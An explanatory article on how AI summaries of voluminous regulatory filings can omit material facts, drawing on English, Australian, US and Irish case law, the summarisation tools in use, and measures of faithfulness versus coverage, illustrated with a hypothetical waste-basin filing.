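# Verifying that AI summaries of voluminous filings omit nothing material

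## What regulators ask AI to summarise, and how a summary is produced

Regulators base their decisions largely on written submissions, such as a developer's application to build, a company's application to sell a drug or a resident's objection to a landfill site. Officials have to take these submissions into account. A filing is everything submitted on one matter, including appendices, data tables and comments from third parties. Many filings are now longer than any official has time to read in full, so public bodies have begun to summarise them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

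Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than fabrications, which are statements that nothing in the filing supports. An official who doubts a fabricated statement can look for its source and find none. When a summary omits a material fact, meaning one that could reasonably change the decision or its conditions, the official has no statement to check. Someone has to go back to the filing to find the omission, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

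### Three kinds of filing

In England, a council must consult the public before it adopts a local plan, the document that sets out where homes, workplaces and infrastructure will go. The draft plan for Greater Cambridge received over 8,400 comments from more than 1,280 people and organisations in the winter of 2025–26, according to Cambridge City Council's *Updated Greater Cambridge Local Plan published ahead of final public consultation* (2026). A single submission can run from a few sentences to over 100 pages (Lord, 2025, *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*). Comments are also spread unevenly across sites. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the two local councils' joint planning service, counted 1,202 comments on a proposed settlement at Grange Farm and one on a builders' merchant's site in the city (*Consultation Statement*, 2026). A summary that gives each site space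 in proportion to its number of comments will cover Grange Farm well but may omit the comment on the builders' merchant's site.

Environmental assessments have fewer authors and are much more detailed. In the United States, major federal actions with significant effects require an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Fact Sheet* (2020) reports that final statements from 2013–2018 averaged 661 pages (the median was 447), with appendices averaging another 1,042. The page limits in the regulations did not apply to appendices, which gave authors a reason to move detail there. Congress tightened the limits in 2023, but *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that 35% of energy-related statements since then exceed 300 pages, excluding appendices. The UK Government's *Streamlining Infrastructure Planning* reports that the papers for major infrastructure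 consents too often run to tens of thousands of pages.

The summaries in a drug application are based on analyses of the main trials, which are based on tables and listings of the underlying data. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, advises companies to make sure that every conclusion can be traced back through these layers. Because the applicant writes the summaries, a model that relies on them will also omit whatever the applicant left out.

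Officials summarise this material partly because the law requires it and partly because they have limited time. Lord explains that an English planning authority has to collate and summarise every public submission. Processing a typical local plan consultation can take up to 450 officer days, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. A planner in Greenwich told the UK housing ministry that her team had three months to work through 3,000 comments and revise the plan, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). American agencies have two years to complete an impact statement, or three for an unusually complex one. Human readers are also imperfect, and Lord notes that planners tend to give more weight to the submissions they read last.

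### The tools in use

The University of Liverpool built PlanAI with Greater Cambridge Shared Planning to summarise consultation comments, and five more English authorities have now tried it. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the UK government has worked with three councils to test a prototype that summarises the key information in householder applications, such as those for loft conversions, and offers an initial assessment. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes PlanAssist, which Google DeepMind developed with the UK government to handle routine checks on the same kind of application. Extract, which is open to every council in England, converts old planning documents and maps into data. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has piloted a tool that condenses asylum interviews. The US Food and Drug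 Administration (FDA) gives its staff a chatbot called Elsa, which now runs on top of a platform that joins more than 40 sources of application and submission data. PermitAI, a project of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has made more than 120,000 American environmental review documents machine-readable.

### The basin file

In a hypothetical example, a company applies to enlarge its waste basin, a lined pond for liquid industrial waste. The filing has 4,000 pages and divides into 12,000 passages, each about a paragraph or one table row long. Scattered through it are 40 material facts.

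One of the 40 is a groundwater reading. The company's consultants write in the main report that the existing basin has not affected groundwater. But one row of a table in an appendix shows a chloride level of 410 milligrams per litre at a monitoring well just downhill of the basin, against a limit of 250. If the reading is right, the basin may already be leaking, and a regulator would want to know that before allowing a bigger one.

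An AI system writes a summary that draws on 1,500 of the 12,000 passages. Most of the other 10,500 don't belong in a summary, since they contain standard wording, repeated descriptions of the site and unremarkable measurements. But if each material fact occupies one passage, only one passage in 300 contains a material fact, and the official can't tell from the summary whether the system used the chloride row.

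### From file to decision

The first step is to collect the submissions. In Greater Cambridge, 80% of the comments arrived through the web, 19% by email and 1% on paper. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* reports that some submissions to an earlier consultation were handwritten notes. All of this material must be entered in a database, because PlanAI uses only what is there, so a summary will omit any appendix that nobody uploads. Respondents may also refuse to have AI summarise their words, and MHCLG reports that about 5% did so in the latest plan consultation. Officers analyse those responses by hand, and someone must then remember to combine the results with the rest.

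Next, software has to extract the text. Zapatka and Landau found that American environmental documents are often in formats that machines cannot read. The newest version of Elsa includes a function that turns scans and images into searchable text. Extraction damages tables most. It can separate a number from its column heading, so that the chloride row comes out as a well name followed by 410 and 250, with nothing to show which figure is the reading and which is the limit. Maps and charts may yield no text at all.

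The next steps, redaction and content filtering, deliberately remove text. Accounts differ on whether PlanAI redacts personal information before it summarises. Green, Lord and colleagues write that it does in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, a set of published answers about the tool's design. In Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Planning Policy Privacy Notice*, however, the councils warn that personal data in a comment will form part of what the tool processes. Whichever is right, redaction can remove more material information than privacy advocates or officials might expect. For example, a home address is personal data, but it may also show that a drinking-water well is 200 metres from the basin.

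The filter for harmful content could also remove material points. According to Green and colleagues, classification models look for content such as discriminatory language, swear words, violent comments and mentions of self-harm, and remove it "from consideration" in the outputs. A public health officer who asks for higher parapets on a footbridge because of past suicides is making a valid planning point in words that the filter looks for. If a neighbour of the basin swears while reporting that the well water tastes of salt, the filter could remove the report as well as the swear word. How often this happens depends on whether the filter drops a word, a sentence or a whole comment, which Green and colleagues do not specify.

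The surviving text then has to reach the model in manageable pieces. A language model processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at one time, and it has to fit the whole prompt, meaning the operator's instructions and the text to work on. At 500 words a page, the basin file comes to about 2.7 million tokens, which may be more than the window holds. Even when the file fits, developers often prefer smaller pieces, because long inputs cost more and models tend to miss things in them.

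One approach is to split the filing into smaller pieces and process every one. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes how PlanAI tags comments, or parts of comments, by the policy or chapter they concern, then summarises all those on the same subject. A comment with the wrong tag goes to the wrong reader. The Greenwich team found that some tags were inaccurate, and overlapping policies made the problem worse.

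The other way is retrieval, in which software selects the passages that the model will receive. Typically it converts the operator's question and each passage into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for prose. But a table row containing only a well name and two figures resembles hardly any question an official would ask, so retrieval could miss the chloride reading while returning every paragraph in which the consultants write that groundwater is unaffected. The 10,500 unused passages can therefore include some that the model received but left out of the summary and others that it never received.

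The model now writes a summary of each part. In PlanAI, each part is one submission, so the summary is a short account of what one respondent wrote. The Local Government Association says the underlying model is bespoke and was trained on 15 years of consultations. But Green and colleagues, three of whom built the tool, write that they repurposed an existing OpenAI model running on Microsoft's Azure service, and refined the tool by comparing its output on past consultations with what officers had published. Their account is more specific and probably more reliable. It implies that a general-purpose model and its instructions mostly determine what the tool treats as important, and that planners influence this only indirectly.

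*The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, a Greater Cambridge Shared Planning evaluation document with the same title as the published answers, includes two summaries of one comment that show how a point can be lost. The officer's summary contains a single complaint, that section 4b.1 of a draft planning document says far too little about the need to improve the existing hospital. The AI summary lists five criticisms of other paragraphs, none of which the officer recorded, and doesn't mention section 4b.1. The officer and the AI may have worked from different parts of one long submission, but an official who read only the AI summary would not learn of the complaint about the hospital.

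Merging turns the separate summaries into one report. PlanAI's merged report opens with an executive summary of the main issues, followed by a more detailed list of points in support and objection, with citations to the submissions that raised them. It also includes an analysis of where the submissions came from. Merging compresses the summaries further and favours points that many people mention. But it can also give rare issues the same weight as common ones. Some of the pilot authorities' thematic reports did not at first distinguish issues raised by many respondents from issues raised by few.

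Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Consultation Statement Appendix 4* (2026) shows what a finished summary can look like, though it does not state whether AI was used. It contains a narrative of the main issues, the councils' response, and a table that lists each point with the reference number of the comment that made it. The narrative closes with the sentence "Other comments picked up a variety of issues", which could cover almost anything. The table helps a reader trace a point back to its author. It is less useful for checking whether all of a submission's points were included, because a submission cited for one point may have made others that the report leaves out.

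Some systems then check the summaries automatically. In PlanAI, a second model compares each summary with the original submission. If they differ, the tool revises the summary and checks it again, and it stores the summary only when the two agree. Asked whether the tool can invent representations, miss key points or mislead, Green and colleagues answer that this is "not possible" by design. That claim is too strong, because a second model that receives the same extracted and filtered text cannot detect what those steps removed, and two models with similar tendencies can both leave out the same thing. The check, as they describe it, also compares single summaries with single submissions, so it would miss a point lost in merging. Greater Cambridge has since added a human check, in which people who comment online see an instant summary of their own words and can amend it before they submit.

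The summary then goes to an officer. Green and colleagues recommend that officers review a sample of the summaries and always go back to the original when they respond to a comment, and the Local Government Association reports that planners still read every comment. This is a lot of work for a few thousand mostly short comments, but it is possible. It won't work for the basin file, which is summarised because nobody is going to read its 4,000 pages. The householder prototype also drafts what a Barnet Council director, in UK Government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, calls the foundations of the officer's own report, so an officer who starts from that draft will mostly correct what is in it.

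The decision-maker has the least direct contact with the filing. In Greater Cambridge the councils announced the revised plan on 8 July 2026, two scrutiny committees were to review it on 14 and 15 July, and a joint cabinet meeting on 21 July was to decide whether it should go forward. Thirteen days is little time to read a plan, its evidence and 8,400 comments, so in practice councillors depend on what officers have written for them. An independent inspector examines the plan afterwards. The councils send the consultation responses with it, so in principle the inspector has everything, including whatever the summaries left out.

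## What makes a fact material

The figure of 40 material facts in the basin file is an assumption made for the example. In a real filing, someone has to decide which facts are material, and much of the guidance comes from court cases about summaries that civil servants wrote for ministers. Judges in these cases usually ask whether the decision-maker lacked information that the law required them to consider, and whether it was important enough to matter, rather than whether the summary was complete.

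### A uranium deposit missing from a brief

The leading case is Australian, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986). Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had found a rich uranium deposit called Ranger 68 on land that Aboriginal groups were claiming under a land rights statute. The commissioner inquiring into the claim had to comment on any harm that granting the land would do to others. Ranger 68 was in the extreme eastern corner of the exploration area, but according to a case note in the *Federal Law Review*, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, the company's witness was vague about its location and left the impression that it was in the centre. The commissioner reasoned that the company would lose little, since only the eastern prospects fell within the land he recommended for grant.

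The company then told the minister the deposit's true location. He postponed a decision on that area and left office. The company wrote to his successor, who also left. The third minister received a departmental summary of outstanding claims that mentioned neither the deposit nor anything the company had sent since the inquiry. He approved the grant, and the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against him.

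Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers can't read everything and may rely on a summary that leaves out trivial facts. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary has not considered a material fact that it omits. If the law required him to consider that fact, and it was not "insignificant or insubstantial", his decision is unlawful. Justice Mason explained that judges work out what a minister must consider from the wording, subject and purpose of the statute, and treat a fact as insignificant if ignoring it could not have materially affected the decision.

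Mason also held that nearly every such statute implies a duty to use the most current material available. This standard is hard to meet when summarizing a long filing, because an outdated statement may appear in dozens of places and its correction in only one letter.

### How far a decision-maker may rely on a summary

Australian courts still apply the same rule. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), a minister had refused to reverse the cancellation of a man's visa after reading a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, but none of the 213 pages of letters and other documents behind them. The court found this lawful because a summary is enough if it is accurate and contains "a full account of the essential content". It treated the man's handwriting and the colour of his language as only elaboration. The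 judges noted limits from earlier cases. A summary may be inappropriate if condensing an argument removes its force, and the decision-maker must read some submissions personally.

Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, points out that the rule assumes expert and impartial civil servants write the summaries. She worries about political pressure on officials, but the assumption is also in doubt when a general-purpose language model writes the summaries.

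In England, the Court of Appeal was more forgiving in *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005), about a ban on the herbal product kava-kava. The court held that the minister's ignorance of certain research did not invalidate the ban. But Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that a minister knows whatever the department's civil servants know. By the same reasoning, a fact does not count as considered merely because an AI system processed it. The judges also said they would have required the government to produce the minister's briefing instead of a description of it, because courts often read a document differently from an honest witness. A regulator that expects a challenge should therefore keep the exact summary the official saw.

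In the US, the starting point is the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had cut their rates without reading or hearing any of the evidence. The court held that, if this was true, they had not received the full hearing that the statute required: "The one who decides must hear." It added that "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse the evidence, provided that the Secretary still considers and appraises the evidence that justifies the decision, but it did not address whether software could fill that role.

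*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) extends the idea from facts to options. The US road safety agency had dropped a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, since the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important aspect of the problem altogether. So if a summary of the basin file covered every measurement but left out a neighbour's proposal for a smaller basin, that omission could still be material.

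### Reports to English planning committees

English councillors usually decide planning applications on the basis of an officer's report, so the cases on misleading reports offer a close parallel to AI summaries. In *Oxton Farms* (1997) and *Mansell* (2017), the Court of Appeal asked whether a report had significantly misled councillors on a matter bearing on their decision, and whether anyone had corrected the error before they voted. Judges read these reports with some generosity and don't hunt for small mistakes. A report can mislead by omission as well as by error. Planning lawyers also speak of "material considerations", but these are subjects that a council must weigh, such as groundwater, whereas the chloride reading is a material fact about that subject.

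Omissions can also arise between two summaries. In 2020 the transport secretary approved a road tunnel near Stonehenge. The examining panel had accepted some of the applicant's findings on harm to heritage assets without summarising them in its report, and the minister's officials didn't summarise them either. According to the High Court's *R (Save Stonehenge WHS Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2022), a law report of the 2021 judgment, the underlying documents had not been before the minister. The court quashed the approval partly for this reason. Estates Gazette's *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* gives the holding that a minister need not read every line of an environmental statement but does need an adequate précis. The government approved the road again in 2023. The Court of Appeal's *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary*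 (2024) reports that a second challenge failed on all five issues, including one about the new briefing.

The same judge applied similar reasoning to the government's climate strategy in 2022. GAVC Law's *A primer on the latest climate litigation judgment* (2022) explains that the minister's briefing omitted data that he was legally obliged to consider and that was not insignificant.

### Investors and auditors

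The US Supreme Court set out a test for materiality in securities law in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder must have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed their vote. The court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, because companies would then bury shareholders in trivia to protect themselves.

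The same trade-off applies to summaries. If "could reasonably change the decision" includes even remote possibilities, thousands of passages in the basin file are material and the summary can't be short. If it includes only facts that would certainly change the decision, the chloride row may not qualify, since the official might approve the basin anyway and require more monitoring.

Auditors treat an error or omission in a company's accounts as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. They usually set this threshold as a sum of money, often around 5% of pre-tax profit. The US securities regulator warned in 1999 against relying on such a percentage alone, since a small error can hide a change from profit to loss. Auditors also set a lower working threshold, because several small errors can add up to a material one. A regulator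 can also consider omissions together, but it has no single total, like profit, to measure them against.

### A definition based on the decision

Decision theory offers a more general definition: a fact is material to the degree that knowing it could change the choice, weighted by the stakes. Suppose that an official would make choice A from the summary alone, and choice B after also learning an omitted fact. Then

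materiality of the fact = expected cost of A − expected cost of B,

with both costs calculated in the light of the fact. If A and B are the same choice, the result is zero. Averaged over everything that a passage might turn out to contain, this quantity is what decision theorists call the value of information.

In the basin file, suppose that enlarging a leaking basin would cause £20 million of damage, and that a £2 million investigation would find any leak in time to prevent it. After reading in the summary that groundwater is unaffected, the official puts the chance of a leak at 5%. Approving at once has an expected cost of £1 million, less than the cost of investigating, so the official approves. Seeing the chloride row would raise the official's estimate to 60%. Approval would then have an expected cost of £12 million, and the official would pay for the investigation instead. The row's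 materiality is the £10 million difference between those two costs. The official's choice switches at a 10% chance of a leak, so a fact that raises the estimate from 5% to 8% is not material by itself.

In practice nobody knows these numbers, and someone has to decide whose losses count. The definition also differs from the law, because a statute can require an official to consider a matter even when it wouldn't change the outcome, and people who make submissions have an interest in a fair hearing whatever the result. English law partly reflects the decision-theoretic view, because since 2015 judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. The definition is more useful for ranking omissions by seriousness than for deciding whether a decision was lawful.

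### Hard cases

Some facts are material only in combination. Suppose one passage describes a repaired tear in the basin's liner and another an unexplained drop in the liquid level. Either one alone would raise the official's estimate from 5% to 8%, which would not change the decision. If the two are independent evidence, together they raise it to about 12.6%, and the official should investigate. A checker who examined the omitted passages one at a time would judge both immaterial. Under the auditor's approach, which works better here, a fact is material if it would change the decision together with other facts in the filing.

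Suppose 3,000 people send the same letter supporting the basin for the jobs it protects, and one hydrogeologist writes that this type of liner fails in hard frost. After the first form letter, the other 2,999 add only the number of people who agree, which may be relevant but which a summary can give in one line. The hydrogeologist's letter could by itself change the estimated risk of a leak. The summary also has to state who wrote it, since the court in *McQueen* repeated that a decision-maker must appreciate who is making a representation. "One respondent raised concerns about the liner" would omit both the writer's expertise and the risk of failure in hard frost.

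Omitting a null result can also lead to a wrong decision, though summarisers may be tempted to skip a test that found nothing. Suppose the official knows about the chloride row and puts the chance of a leak at 60%. The company has put dye in the existing basin, and none has appeared in the well. If the dye would show up in 95% of leaks, the chance of a leak falls to about 7%, and the £2 million investigation is no longer worthwhile. If it would show up in only half of leaks, the chance is still 43%. So the summary needs both the null result and the sensitivity of the test.

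A caveat is material if restoring it to the summary would change the decision based on that summary. Suppose consultants wrote that a basin has not affected groundwater "at the wells sampled in 2021". If the well downhill of it was not sampled that year, their conclusion is little evidence about whether the basin leaks. A summary that repeats the conclusion without the quoted words distorts it.

Leaving a chloride reading out of the summary does no harm if the official deciding the case remembers it from last year's inspection. But often the person who knows it is an inspector in another office, and Sedley's reasoning suggests that this isn't enough. Staff also change. In the Peko-Wallsend case, the department had been told the true location of the deposit, but the minister had changed by the time of the decision. It is safer to include the fact unless the decision-maker has confirmed that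 they know it.

### Can anyone certify a general summary as complete?

All these cases depend on the choice in question and on what else the official believes. This gives rise to an argument that nobody can certify a general summary as complete before the issues are known:

1. Whether a fact is material depends on the options open to the official, on what the law requires them to consider and on what they already believe.
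2. Officials often commission a general summary before they know all of this, because objections, new evidence and proposed conditions are still arriving.
3. A fact that has no bearing on the issues known at that point can become material when a new issue arises.
4. A summary much shorter than the filing omits many facts, and nobody can rule out that a later issue will turn on one of them.
5. To certify the summary as complete is to guarantee that it omits no fact material to the eventual decision.
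6. Therefore nobody can certify a general summary as complete before the issues are known.

Ranger 68 illustrates the third premise. Its exact location in the exploration area became crucial once the commissioner reasoned that the company would lose only its eastern prospects.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge. Regulators have seen many waste basins, and an experienced regulator could predict most of the issues. The argument rules out a guarantee that nothing material is missing, but it allows a well-founded judgement that a material omission is unlikely. There are also three practical replies to the argument.

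Some statutes settle part of the question in advance by listing issues that must be addressed. Environmental assessment rules name subjects that every statement must cover, and the Australian land rights statute required the commissioner to comment on harm to others. Such a list helps an official notice that a summary has no section on groundwater, but it doesn't identify which of several hundred groundwater readings matters. Other statutes give little guidance. The judges in *McQueen* observed that a minister exercising the broad visa power may be obliged to consider few matters.

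Another approach is to replace the general summary with a separate one for each issue, such as leaks, traffic and odour. This makes the request much more precise, but sometimes the omitted fact is the only thing that would raise the issue. An official who believed the consultants might never ask for a summary of the evidence about leaks without first seeing the chloride row.

After consultation has closed and the officer has drafted reasons for the decision, the system makes a second pass through the whole filing for anything that bears on those reasons, including passages that the first summary didn't use. In the Peko-Wallsend case, a search for anything about the eastern prospects should have found the company's letters. The second pass has to use the filing itself, since a search of the first summary would repeat its omissions. It takes more work, and it can still miss an issue that nobody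 has thought of.

Together, the replies support a narrower certificate, which says only that the summary covers the material facts on a stated list of issues. To find material facts on other issues, someone has to look through the passages the summary didn't use, without a particular question in mind.

### The Aughinish Alumina litigation

Aughinish Alumina runs a refinery in County Limerick, Ireland, and wants to raise the large disposal area where it stores its waste, called red mud. The order of events in the case shows that AI did not leave anything out, though this is easy to misremember because the case involves an ignored submission, a planning report edited with ChatGPT and a quashed permission.

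In August 2022 An Bord Pleanála, then Ireland's planning appeals board, allowed the company to deposit another eight million cubic metres of red mud. An environmental group, Futureproof Clare, challenged the permission, and in May 2023 the board told the High Court that it would not defend the case. The Irish Times' *An Bord Pleanála concedes in challenge to approval of increased disposal capacity* reported that the board was understood to have accepted that it did not consider a submission from An Taisce, a heritage body with a formal role in planning. The omission was serious, but ChatGPT could not have caused it, because the board made its decision three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

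The court quashed the permission and the application went back to the board. In October 2024 the board's minutes recorded that an inspector might have written parts of a new report after using ChatGPT. According to The Journal's *An Bord Pleanála raised concerns over use of ChatGPT for inspector's report* (2025), the inspector had reported this to the board, which described the use as "editing and formatting certain aspects" of the report. The board scrapped the report and gave the file to a new inspector, and a newly constituted board granted permission in March 2025. Two groups sought judicial review that May, and one, Environmental Trust Ireland, reportedly based its case partly on the ChatGPT episode.

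On 19 June 2026 Mr Justice Holland quashed the new permission. Irish Legal News' *High Court quashes Aughinish Alumina expansion in landmark environmental ruling* (2026) reports that he found serious deficiencies in the planning process, including in the assessment of seepage and flood risk. He also found that software had retrospectively altered the planning body's statutory records, making them "materially false". An omission from an AI summary was not among the reasons for quashing the permission. The board had already discarded the report edited with ChatGPT, which was reportedly used for editing and formatting, not for condensing the file. The 2023 concession is the event most relevant to omissions, because it shows that a single unread submission can be enough to lose a permission.

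### What lawyers say about AI summaries

Former U.S. federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies make with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments. The concern is that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but nobody can generally explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Challengers would have a more concrete argument if the AI omitted a comment on an important aspect of the problem and the agency never addressed it. They could then rely on *State Farm* without explaining how the AI worked.

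Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a February 2026 legal opinion by the British barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, examines the Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. The barristers see no difficulty with omissions if the official also considers the source material in full. But if the official relies on the summaries instead, and they omit relevant information, the barristers see a significant risk that the official has failed to take relevant evidence into account. In their view, it is not enough that the AI tool took that evidence into account.

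The barristers add that the Home Office should investigate the tools' accuracy before adopting them, and that its quality tests should measure how far the tools identify or disregard material facts. They also argue that asylum seekers have a right to know about the tool and to see its summary of their interview. This would help catch omissions, because asylum seekers know what they said. The Home Office has said it won't tell applicants, because the summary is an extra aid and officials must still review the full transcript. But the barristers could find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all of the source material.

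The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation, and no court has ruled on it, but its central point follows closely from the older cases, including Peko-Wallsend. Officials can't rely on the full text of the basin file as a fallback, as they can with an interview transcript, so the regulator would have to defend the summary itself. It would probably need evidence that the summary met something like the Australian standard of a full account of the essential content.

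## Omission, distortion and fabrication, and how each is measured

A regulator would need to measure what a summary left out to show a court that it gave a full account of a filing. Most published quality scores for AI summaries instead measure whether the source supports the summary's statements. A summary can score very well on that and still omit a quarter of the material facts.

### Two scores for one summary

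We treat the filing as a set of facts, F, and the summary as a set of statements, S. Each fact f has a weight w(f) that reflects how much it matters to the decision, and immaterial facts have a weight of zero. An omission is a fact with a weight above zero that no statement in S conveys. A distortion is a statement that corresponds to a fact in F but changes its meaning. A fabrication is a statement that corresponds to no fact in F.

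Faithfulness is the share of the summary's statements that the filing supports:

faithfulness = (number of statements in S that F supports) ÷ (number of statements in S)

Coverage is the share of the filing's material facts, by weight, that the summary conveys:

coverage = (sum of w(f) over the facts that S conveys) ÷ (sum of w(f) over all the facts in F)

If every material fact has the same weight, coverage is the number of material facts in the summary divided by the number in the filing.

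Suppose the summary of the basin file contains 60 statements, and the filing supports 59 of them. The other gives the date of a liner inspection that appears nowhere in the filing, so it is a fabrication. Faithfulness is 59/60, or 98%. The summary conveys 30 of the 40 material facts, so with equal weights its coverage is 75%. The chloride reading is among the ten missing facts. One of the 59 supported statements is that the company's consultants found no effect on groundwater. This statement raises the faithfulness score because the consultants did write that, even though the omitted chloride reading is evidence against their finding.

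A fabrication lowers only faithfulness, and an omission lowers only coverage. A distortion of a material fact lowers both, because the filing doesn't support the statement and the reader doesn't learn the fact. A summary can get high faithfulness by including very little. If it has one correct sentence that conveys one of 40 material facts, its faithfulness is 100% but its coverage is 2.5%. A copy of the whole filing would score 100% on both, so some researchers also score conciseness.

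### Comparing a summary with human summaries

In 2003, the Document Understanding Conference, which evaluated summarisation systems, measured coverage by comparing each system's summary with a 100-word summary that a person had written of the same documents. Software split the person's summary into clauses, and a judge estimated how much of each clause's meaning the system's summary expressed, in steps of 20%. The score was the average of these estimates. People choose different content when they summarise the same documents, so a good summary could score as low as 0.1.

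Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the pyramid method in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). Several people summarise the same documents. An annotator then identifies the pieces of content that recur and weights each by the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all four summaries of documents about the Lockerbie bombing conveyed that two Libyans had been accused, so that piece had a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that piece had a weight of 3.

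A new summary's score is the total weight of its pieces of content divided by the highest total possible with the same number of pieces. Suppose two pieces weigh 4 and four weigh 3. The best four-piece summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with pieces weighing 4, 3 and 1, plus one that nobody else included and that therefore weighs 0, totals 8 and scores 57%.

The method works less well for filings. It weights each fact by how many readers include it in their summaries, so if only one of five readers noticed the chloride row, the row would get the lowest weight above zero. A very short summary can score 100%, since the method compares it only with others of the same length. Nenkova and Passonneau also needed at least five human summaries to get stable scores, and no regulator will assign five people to read 4,000 pages.

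### Atomic facts, questions and key facts

Later measures use language models for much of the reading. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a trusted source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. Splitting sentences matters because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies checked against Wikipedia.

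This measures faithfulness, and Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. They also assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, but filings often do. If the summary of the basin file stated outright that groundwater is unaffected, a checker would find the consultants' sentence and mark the statement as supported without reaching the chloride row.

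In principle, someone could reverse the procedure by splitting the filing into atomic facts and looking for each one in the summary. But FActScore also gives every fact the same weight. If each of the 12,000 passages in the basin file held three facts, there would be 36,000 to look for, and a perfect summary that conveyed only the 40 material ones would score about 0.1%.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) reviews another family of measures, which generate questions from one text and answer them from another. To measure coverage, the questions have to come from the filing and the answers from the summary alone. The question "What was the highest chloride reading downhill of the basin?" would expose the omission, because the summary doesn't answer it. But software that drew its questions from the main report would more probably ask whether the basin has affected groundwater. The summary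 would give the consultants' answer, no, which matches the report, so the test would miss the omission. Taking the questions from the summary and the answers from the filing measures faithfulness instead.

FineSurE scores completeness, which is close to coverage. A language model first checks each sentence of the summary for factual errors, then marks which sentences, if any, convey each key fact on a list. In an example from Song and colleagues, one of a summary's three sentences is free of errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences relate to a key fact, so conciseness is about two-thirds. At least one of those two sentences must contain an error, so FineSurE can give credit for a key fact in a sentence that is partly wrong.

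The completeness score is only as reliable as the list of key facts. Song and colleagues prefer a list written by people, who understand what matters in their field, but a language model can extract one when no human list exists. If that model overlooked the chloride row, a summary without the row could score 100%. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) still uses FineSurE's scores, and notes that completeness and conciseness do not directly assess faithfulness.

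### Why faithfulness got more attention

Coverage has been studied for longer, but faithfulness became the main concern once language models began writing fluent text with invented details. Faithfulness also takes much less work to check. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmitEHR* that research has mainly targeted fabrications, which a checker can look for one claim at a time. For the basin file, that means checking 60 statements instead of 12,000 passages.

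Checking faithfulness also takes less judgement than checking coverage. A reader can establish that an inspection date is invented without deciding how important inspections are. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that a summary can leave out a decision, a quantity or a condition even when the source supports everything in it. Software that searches for such omissions is fairly new. So when a supplier advertises a summariser as 98% accurate, the figure is probably for faithfulness, and a regulator should ask for a coverage figure as well.

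### Types of distortion

Distortions are more varied than fabrications. The examples below are all from the hypothetical basin file.

| Type | In the filing | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualification | The new liner will meet the standard if the company first drains the ground beneath it. | The new liner will meet the standard. |
| Overgeneralisation | The two nearest farms made no complaints about odour in 2024. | Neighbours have no complaints about odour. |
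| Detached number | A well just downhill of the basin had 410 milligrams of chloride per litre, against a limit of 250. | Chloride levels reached 410 milligrams per litre. |
| Changed emphasis | The consultants' main recommendation is to replace the old liner before any enlargement. | Replacing the liner comes ninth in a list of maintenance tasks, after repainting the fence. |
| False balance | The liner cracked in 11 of 12 frost tests. | Frost tests of the liner gave mixed results. |

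A checker who takes the summary one statement at a time should catch the lost qualification and the overgeneralisation. The other three are harder to catch because the figure of 410 is in the filing, the frost tests did have differing results, and listing a recommendation ninth doesn't make it false. FineSurE defines seven types of factual error, including wrong entities and wrong circumstances, but none covers emphasis or balance, which depend on the summary as a whole.

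An omission can also distort the statements around it. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a hospital pilot in which an AI summary correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The summary left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it could easily conclude that the infection still needed treating. One physician rated the error as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers saw no risk.

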